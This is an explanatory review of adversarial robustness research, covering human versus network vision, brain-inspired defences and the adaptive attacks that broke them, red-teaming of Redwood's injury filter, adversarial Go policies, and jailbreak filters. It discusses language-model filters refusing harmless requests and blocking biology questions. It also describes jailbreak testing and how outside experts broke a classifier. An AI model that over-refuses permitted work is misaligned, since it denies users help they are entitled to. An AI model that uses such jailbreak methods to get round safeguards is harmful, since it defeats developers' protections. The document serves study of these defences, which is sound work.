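Attacks on people depend on how closely the networks used to make them resemble human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this resemblance with 1,008 artificial images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the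 time.

The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and every human choice had to match one of them. One classifier could still have matched people in most of its comparisons, but none did. On images designed to make two of the other classifiers disagree, the same four matched people on 65% to 72% of choices. Another 17 robust networks averaged 67.3%, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time.

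These failures don't contradict the networks' measured robustness, because the images were not small changes to photographs. But they suggest that an attack made with a robust network will miss many of the errors that only people make. The four classifiers behaved much more like people when the images targeted other networks, and in every experiment so far people have had the same advantage of not being targeted directly. Reznik and colleagues note that directly targeting one observer is difficult, so nobody knows whether individual people have similar weaknesses of their own.

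### When an attacked image no longer shows its label

The usual perturbation budgets are meant to be too small to change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this using the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack with the usual 8/255 budget. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

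The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the original images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid.

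They called 39% of the invalid images deceptive because most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In these images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The others were ambiguous, with no recognisable object.

The study's 90.46% estimate of human accuracy comes from adding the images that people labelled correctly, about 1,675 on average, to the 7,371 that the network labelled correctly under attack. This assumes that people would have labelled all 7,371 correctly. If they had missed 5% of them, the estimate would be 86.8%.

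Even without that assumption, the figure would not measure people's accuracy under attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack searched each box for an image that fooled the network, and the raters saw only the images it found. An attack on people would search the same boxes for images that people get wrong. The 90.46% is therefore an upper limit on the raters' robust accuracy, and the true value could be far lower. Comparing it with the network's 73.71% is also unfair, since the attack targeted only the network. The estimate is close to the predicted plateau of about 90% for trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as support for the prediction, but the human figure depends on which network they attacked.

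The invalid images still matter for the benchmark, because scoring uses the original label even if the attack has turned a deer into a convincing horse. A classifier that sees the picture as people do then gets it wrong. Perfect robust accuracy would require the classifier to answer "deer" when nearly everyone sees a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving out the invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
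|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated upper limit) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Excluding invalid images raises both the network's score and the human estimate by about 6 points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. These images help explain why a score of 100% may be out of reach, but not why the network trails the human estimate.

The corrected benchmark has its own problem, because the list of invalid images belongs to one network. An attack on a different network would change the same photographs in different ways and spoil a different set. Some of the 727 may also have been unclear before the attack, since people mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. And three raters who all helped to run the study are a very small sample. (The team has put some of the images online as a quiz.)

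*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect on CIFAR-100, in a corrected attack on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. Successful attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, though this was an informal observation without a count.

The deceptive images also bear on whether any classifier can be both accurate and robust. There are about 280 of them, nearly 3% of the test set. Each is within 8/255 of a photograph from one class, but most raters thought it showed another. That 3% is less than the 7.6% needed for an unavoidable conflict to explain the average loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could be an underestimate because the attack wasn't designed to find close pairs of images. It could also be too high, because a picture that looks like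 a horse to three people may not be one that a camera would ever produce.

### How accurate people are on unmodified images

People aren't the most accurate classifiers on the standard datasets. The three raters' accuracy on the 2,629 originals works out at 85% to 89%, depending on whether the reported 25% drop is relative or in percentage points. Even if they had labelled every other CIFAR-10 test image correctly, their standard accuracy would have been only 96% to 97%. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% and the record robust network 93.7%.

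*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known human error rate on ImageNet. A trained annotator who could give five labels per image missed the right one on 5.1% of 1,500 images, compared with 6.8% for the best network of 2014. Reznik and colleagues note that networks have since matched or passed people on this benchmark.

So people are less accurate than the best ordinary networks and more robust than ordinary networks to the attacks tried so far. This is consistent with people also giving up some accuracy for robustness, perhaps by ignoring faint patterns that predict the label. But the lower accuracy has simpler explanations. The networks learned from tens of thousands of labelled images from the same collection, while most people have never had to classify pictures 32 pixels wide. Many ImageNet classes are also unfamiliar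 to people. Elsayed and colleagues merged classes into broader ones because few participants would recognize, for example, a Chesapeake Bay retriever.

Testing for a trade-off in people would require making the same person more robust and checking whether their accuracy on unmodified images fell. Viewing time is the one setting that experimenters can easily change, and longer viewing seems to improve both robustness and accuracy. In a brief glimpse, people make more mistakes on unmodified images and are also easier to mislead.

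## What might explain human robustness, and does copying it help machines?

People resist the attacks that defeat ordinary networks, though nobody knows how they would do against an attack designed for them. Researchers have suggested several features of biological vision that might explain this resistance. Because such a feature is hard to remove from a person, researchers usually test it by building it into a network and measuring the change in robustness. An improvement shows that the feature can make a network more robust, but not that it makes people robust.

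### A simulated visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many of its cells respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width, and their responses vary randomly even when the image stays the same. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks whose internal activity better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

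They then replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a model of V1. Fixed filters pick out stripes of different orientations and widths, and feed two kinds of simulated cell, one more sensitive to a stripe's exact position than the other. Each cell adds random noise whose variance equals its response, as real neurons roughly do. Training adjusts only the layers after this front end.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
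|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

Averaged over six PGD attacks, the simulated V1 seems to match adversarial training in robustness while losing less than a third as much standard accuracy. But these attacks had very small budgets, at most 1/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the adversarially trained network had trained at 4/255. The V1 network scored about 30% at 1/255 alone and was close to chance at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget.

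Removing the noise from the front end lowered measured robust accuracy by 30.6 points, to about 20%, and raised standard accuracy by 2.6 points. Removing any other single part lowered robust accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The front end predicts real V1 responses about equally well with and without the noise, so a closer match to V1 can't explain the difference in robustness. Sampling the filters' properties uniformly, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, left robustness unchanged.

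The noise has its full effect only when combined with the filters. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the same noise gave less than half of the total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. Much of the noise's benefit comes from its effect on training. A network trained with the noise kept more than half of its gain when the noise was switched off for both the attack and the test, so the later layers had learned to rely on less fragile patterns. Adding noise to the input image was much less useful. A network trained on images with deliberately confusing noise, along with images in altered styles, scored only 17.3% under the same attacks.

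Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop seven networks with this front end because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suggest that masked gradients may have inflated the earlier results. AutoAttack's failure to run is weak evidence of that, and Dapello and colleagues had guarded against it by averaging ten gradients at each step to cancel the noise. When they averaged 128 gradients and tuned the step size, accuracy at 1/255 fell only from 29% to 26%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary network. The gain against tiny perturbations is probably real, though an adaptive attack by independent researchers would be better evidence.

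### Training networks to match neural recordings

Another approach trains a network both to label images correctly and to produce internal activity that resembles the activity of recorded neurons. In an early example that Dapello and colleagues cite, training a network to respond more like mouse V1 made it more robust to noise and attacks on grey-scale CIFAR images. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques and report gains in adversarial robustness and in agreement with human choices.

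These experiments change the training and observe the result, so they are causal evidence that training towards neural data helps. They don't identify what in the data is responsible. Any extra goal restricts what a network can learn, and that restriction alone might improve robustness. To attribute the benefit to the neural data, an experiment has to show that equally strong training towards arbitrary targets helps less. Shao, Ren and colleagues still raise the mechanism as a question in an abstract for a 2026 vision conference.

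Copying neurons may also make machines only so robust. Guo and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on monkey neurons and concluded that the internal representations of adversarially trained networks are already as robust as the neurons, and that the general belief in copying primate representations "might not be well-founded". A perfect copy of the neurons might be no more robust than an adversarially trained network, unless later stages of the brain correct the errors.

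### The band of detail people use

An image contains coarse patterns, such as the outline of a dog, and fine ones, such as its fur. Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is by the number of light–dark cycles across the image. If people use only a narrow band of frequencies to recognise objects, perturbations outside that band should affect them little, but could still mislead a network that uses a wider band.

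Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured the frequency band by adding noise at one range of frequencies at a time and finding how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. People used a band one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide.

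The difference fits the explanation, but the effect of adversarial training doesn't, because it made networks more robust and their bands even wider. Among adversarially trained networks, three properties of the band (its width, its centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise) together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. Subramanian and colleagues measured robustness with 32-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but they only compared existing networks and didn't test the effect of narrowing a network's band.

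The V1 experiments include a rough test of that suggestion. Removing the filters for fine stripes lowered measured robust accuracy by 3.8 points and standard accuracy by 4.7. Removing the filters for coarse stripes lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and barely changed standard accuracy. Neither removal helped against attacks, but the later layers could still have used a wide band of what remained. The narrow human band is therefore still a possible explanation, though no causal evidence supports it.

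### Eye movements and several resolutions at once

Small involuntary jumps of the eye, called microsaccades, constantly shift the image on the retina, and larger movements bring different parts of a scene into the sharp centre of vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that even the smallest jumps, of about 2 arcminutes, are larger than the finest detail the eye can resolve, about 1 arcminute. These jumps are usually thought to keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust, since a perturbation has to work on many shifted and blurred views.

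Their defence imitates this by giving a network four copies of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Each copy gets its own random noise, small shift, and change of contrast and colour. The defence also trains a simple classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers and combines their predictions, because when an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers mostly still respond as they would to a dog.

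CrossMax combines the layers' scores in a way that prevents one very confident layer from determining the result, as it could with a plain average. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is zero, then shifts each label's scores so that the label's highest score across layers is zero. A label's final score is its third-highest score across the layers, so an attacker has to alter the scores from several layers to change it.

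The table shows the reported results for a ResNet-152 without adversarial training, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences at 8/255.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: standard / robust | CIFAR-100: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 89.2% / 41.4% | 65.7% / 25.0% |
| Resolutions and layers | 87.1% / 53.1% | 65.7% / 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2% / 71.9% | 67.7% / 48.2% |

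At the time, the records on RobustBench were 73.7% for CIFAR-10 and 42.7% for CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised the combined networks' scores to 78.1% and 51.3%, but lowered their standard accuracy to 87.0% and 61.2%.

Zhang and colleagues, who found the masked gradients mentioned earlier, trained a single network with the released code. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 62%, matching the figure in the code's documentation. They then strengthened the attack step by step, using 100 test images for each dataset.

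| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the more successful of this attack and a similar one on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The most revealing step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, which made the network easier to attack, and then apply the perturbations found for that network to the real one. This lowered accuracy by a further 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 points on CIFAR-100. If CrossMax had provided real protection, those perturbations should mostly have failed.

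A known check on attacks would have exposed the problem. The check rebuilds the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have a harmful perturbation nearby, then measures how often the attack finds one. The original attack did so for only 60% of images.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the combined networks behind the 72% figure because nobody had released them. The combination uses the same ingredients, so a similar collapse is likely, but the 11% figure doesn't measure its accuracy. These results also don't separate the effect of the resolutions from that of the layers. Using several views at once may still help a little, since an ordinary network would typically score about 0% at this budget. The experiment doesn't support the idea that eye movements make people robust.

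### Feedback, viewing time and moving scenes

Most image classifiers pass a picture through their layers once. In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and longer viewing gives these signals time to correct a first impression. The human evidence is mixed. People are easier to mislead in a brief glimpse, but perturbations made with robust networks disrupted people's answers about equally at viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds.

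The V1 study includes a limited machine test of this idea. One of its three basic designs, CORnet-S, is recurrent, meaning it runs activity through some of its layers repeatedly. The stronger attacks, with budgets of up to 1/255, still reduced its accuracy almost to chance, and the V1 front end helped CORnet-S as it helped the other two. The loops in CORnet-S stay within individual simulated brain areas, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from feedback between areas.

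People also learn from years of moving scenes, whereas most networks learn from separate photographs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that a person sees an object from many angles and distances and in changing light. A faint pixel pattern that predicts "cat" in one frame may be gone in the next, so learning from moving scenes could make a network less likely to rely on it.

As a film plays, its frames trace a curved path through the space of possible images. Biological vision represents this path as a straighter one, which makes the next frame easier to predict. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports a similar effect in robust networks without feedback. Because these networks were already robust, the result doesn't show that learning from moving scenes makes a network robust.

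### Training networks to use the parts people use

Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University has tried to make networks rely on the same parts of an image as people do. In nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs, participants in its ClickMe project marked the parts of an object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels, that helped them recognise it. A training method called the neural harmonizer adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel affects its answer, differs from a map of these marks at any of several scales.

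Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tested 283 networks on 1,000 images with two measures. Perturbation tolerance is the average $\ell_2$ length of the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds. Adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between the perturbation and the human map, which is high when the attack mostly changes pixels that people consider important.

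More accurate networks had higher tolerance (a rank correlation of 0.70) but lower alignment (−0.53). Harmonized networks improved on both measures and kept their ImageNet accuracy. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one but had lower tolerance (14.69, compared with 23.95). In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 update, Feng, Linsley and colleagues report that adversarial training and harmonization each improve both measures, but only harmonized networks keep their accuracy. A network can therefore rely on human-relevant pixels and gain some tolerance while keeping high standard accuracy.

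Neither measure gives a robust accuracy. The average tolerance can be high even when many images are fragile. If half the images changed label after a perturbation of length 1 and the other half only after one of length 29, the average would be 15, but an attacker with a budget of 2 would succeed on half the images. The 2023 attack was also weak, with only three PGD steps and a search over budgets, so the true smallest perturbations may be much shorter. The paper gives 10 as the largest budget in the search, which is below both averages above, so the budgets and the averages must be on different scales. Neither is easy to compare with a standard budget.

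The study's tolerance scores seem too high. Its most accurate network, a very large transformer with no adversarial training, had about the same tolerance as adversarially trained ResNets. Yet other undefended networks, including a large transformer tested on CIFAR-10, have had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget.

The alignment score has a different weakness. Harmonization trains the gradient to match the human map, and PGD follows the gradient, so some overlap between PGD's perturbations and the map is almost guaranteed. Linsley and colleagues expect such perturbations to affect people too, which would make them easier to notice. Testing that would require showing the perturbed images to people, and measuring worst-case robustness would still require a strong adaptive attack.

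### Human-looking gradients without human data

Adversarial training can also make networks resemble human vision more closely, without any human or neural data beyond the labels. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as an image. For ordinary networks it looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other features that people notice. They also used PGD to make very large changes to images, up to an $\ell_2$ length of 40 on ImageNet, 40 times the budget used in training. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like another class, while attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original.

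Their explanation is that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too has to rely more on the patterns people use. Here, adversarial training causes the human-like gradient.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the converse, that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their own defence is a counterexample. Attacks on it that started from a blank image could produce recognisable features of a chosen class, yet its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 11%. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but low robustness.

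### Which explanations have causal support

Combining noise with V1-like filters has the clearest causal support, because researchers removed each part and measured the effect, though only for very small perturbations. There is also some causal evidence for training on neural recordings, but the mechanism is unknown. Harmonization changes which parts of an image a network relies on and how it responds to a weak attack, but its effect on worst-case robustness is unknown. So far, the narrow frequency band, eye movements, feedback and learning from moving scenes explain human robustness only by analogy.

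Resemblance to the brain is, on its own, a poor predictor of robustness. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks on 106 tests of brain similarity, human-like behaviour and performance on visual tasks, then attacked them with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at the larger ones. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including one of V1 responses to textures and several of whether a network classifies by shape or texture. The V1 result fits the correlation that Dapello and colleagues found, probably because both used the same recordings.

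Adversarial training doesn't consistently make networks more brain-like either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine robust ImageNet networks were no more similar to two higher visual areas of macaques than ordinary networks were, although they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. But *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that images made with a robust network controlled the firing of monkey neurons more precisely than images made with an ordinary one. The two experiments measure different things, and the choice of measure matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different networks often get similar brain-similarity scores, so the scores may not distinguish more brain-like networks from less brain-like ones.

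Human choices allow a more direct comparison. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust networks in 2026 and found that neither accuracy under attack, standard accuracy, nor size significantly predicted how often a network agreed with people.

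## Does the same pattern appear outside image classification?

Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget. Changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a description of an injury, and a complete rewrite can keep the meaning. Researchers studying robustness in text or games therefore usually don't limit the size of the change. An attacker may submit any text or play any legal move, and human judges or the rules of the game determine what counts as a failure. A system is then robust if finding failures takes a lot of time or computation.

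### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a text classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a story (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, and the classifier rejects the new sentence if it introduces an injury to any character.

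The researchers set the classifier to reject any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, where 100% means certain injury. Even before adversarial training, it missed two of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 ordinary snippets, or about one miss per 50,000 snippets. Contractors trying to fool the classifier took 20 minutes to find each miss.

Adversarial training used three kinds of adversary in turn:

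- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand until the classifier accepted one.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each lowered the score.

Every version of the classifier learned from 166,210 snippets, with adversarial ones replacing ordinary ones, so extra data can't explain the differences.

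| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Minutes per successful attack, by hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 2 | 24.5% | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took and had no measurable downside. The classifier rejected slightly fewer harmless snippets, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones whether or not the classifier had been adversarially trained. Missed injuries were too few to compare, since even a doubling of the rate would not be detectable in a test with two misses.

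This is weak evidence that text classifiers can become robust without losing accuracy, because the training added so little robustness. The classifier was still easy to break, taking 26 minutes instead of 13.

The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped that no one would be able to find an injury the system let through, but it still failed on random samples and on some blatant cases. In about 40 minutes, one of them used the tool to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier scored at 0.10%. The classifier had also barely learned from the tool-made examples. With a cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out ones harmless, although most described injuries. The team blamed a small network and too few examples, and suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising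 signs of the team's own attacks. That would also explain why ordinary accuracy didn't suffer. They did not regard the project as proof that the approach fails, since better training choices might have worked.

### Go programs and newly trained opponents

It is still an open question whether a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, but a program that plays the board game Go can, in principle, be both. Go is finite and has fixed rules, so some strategy secures the best possible result against every opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore see no fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Go, and chose the game as a favourable place to look for robustness.

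The Go experiments used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 64 visits it already plays better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo's superhuman strength does not protect it from an adversarial opponent. Researchers trained the opponent by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won 72% of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, though it was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat. To win, it let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo had wrongly judged to be safe. People can easily learn to avoid this "cyclic attack".

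Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The table gives the share of games that the attacking program won.

| Defence | Known adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built cyclic positions added to KataGo's training | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 90% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 2.5% | 78% |

The first row shows the same pattern as many image defences. KataGo never lost to the original adversary, so its obscurity to that attack was at least 92 percentage points. The new adversary used a slight variant of the old strategy, and training it took 8% of the computation spent on the defence. In the second row, training the new adversary took 26% of the computation spent on the program it beat.

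The third defence changed the network's design to test whether convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, were the cause. The change didn't help, and even the original adversary occasionally won against the new kind of network, which it had never played before. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that learns only by playing itself rarely encounters strategies it wouldn't use.

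Most of the new attacks were also cyclic, with differences in shape that hardly matter to a human player. In the non-cyclic "gift attack", KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

More search made attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the second row at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 90% against the same program still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

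In the repeated rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. They don't settle how much this would weaken its normal play. They made 18% of the training games in each round adversarial, and accepted that this might make the program weaker in ordinary games.

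### Right once and right every time

Current language models show a related gap on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

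The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ were correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Under this rule, a model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 33% for that family, even though its single-try accuracy is 95.8%. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

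If a model's mistakes were independent, 97% accuracy on single tries would give only about a 61% chance of getting all 16 answers right. The real scores are higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra almost always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, so its losses come mostly from the variants. Across all models, repeated failure on the same question and inconsistency between tries contribute about equally to the losses.

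A small change to a question can greatly affect how often models get it wrong. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

This gap is between average and consistent performance. It doesn't measure worst-case performance, because nobody searched for a wording that would make the tested model fail. The variants were fixed in advance and the repeated answers are random draws, so the test resembles checking an image classifier on a handful of perturbations and requiring it to get them all right. An attacker who could try any rewording would find at least as many failures, so 86% is an upper limit on how often these models would correctly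 answer every fair rewording of such questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions and variants that had made at least one of a few earlier models fail, so the tested models are probably more reliable on everyday questions than these scores suggest. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection did not target those 16.

People might not be perfectly consistent either. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and a reviewer attributed their mistakes to carelessness rather than unclear questions. Nobody tested the raters on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

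### Harmless requests refused

Every question in *Humanity's First Exam* is harmless, so Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Such refusals are the main drawback of making language models resist misuse. Developers add filters, classifiers that read a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. People try to get past these filters with "jailbreaks", unusual prompts meant to disguise the request. A stricter filter stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests, just as robust image classifiers mislabel more unmodified images.

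How much a false refusal matters depends on the use. The injury classifier rejected a quarter of all harmless sentences with almost no loss of quality, because the language model could write another one. Writing another sentence doesn't help someone whose medical question is blocked.

Measured over all traffic, the refusal rates are low and have fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% with a system that was also harder to defeat. The system now judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. It also uses a first check that takes little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate second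 check, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't block anyone.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This doesn't guarantee that no such jailbreak exists. An earlier version of the system survived the same kind of paid testing, but experts outside the programme later broke it using automated tools and considerable effort.

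The 0.05% figure also doesn't show which users are affected. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or pathogens, so a filter is very unlikely to block them by mistake. If 1% of conversations were about biology and all the refusals were in those conversations, the filter would block one biology conversation in 20.

Filters that rarely step in overall can still make a model much less useful in one subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's filters stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, usually by passing the request to a weaker model. But the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. The size of the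 drop suggests that the test counted blocked questions as wrong.

Developers can move along the trade-off or improve it, and Anthropic did both within two months. In June it trained a new filter to stop a reported jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August the company rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it on new data, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the filter still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, most of the earlier refusals were due to the first filter's limitations and weren't necessary for safety.

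*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 32 models in which safer models also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation suggests that many developers have made their models safer partly by making them more cautious. It doesn't prove that safety requires false refusals, since a model that refuses more of everything would probably look safer too.

Some requests would be hard for any filter to sort because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon can ask the same question. Without information about who is asking, the filter has to refuse both or answer both. Anthropic has responded by giving some vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions. For everyone else, the safeguards on the current model, Fable 5.2, remain "intentionally broad", according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.
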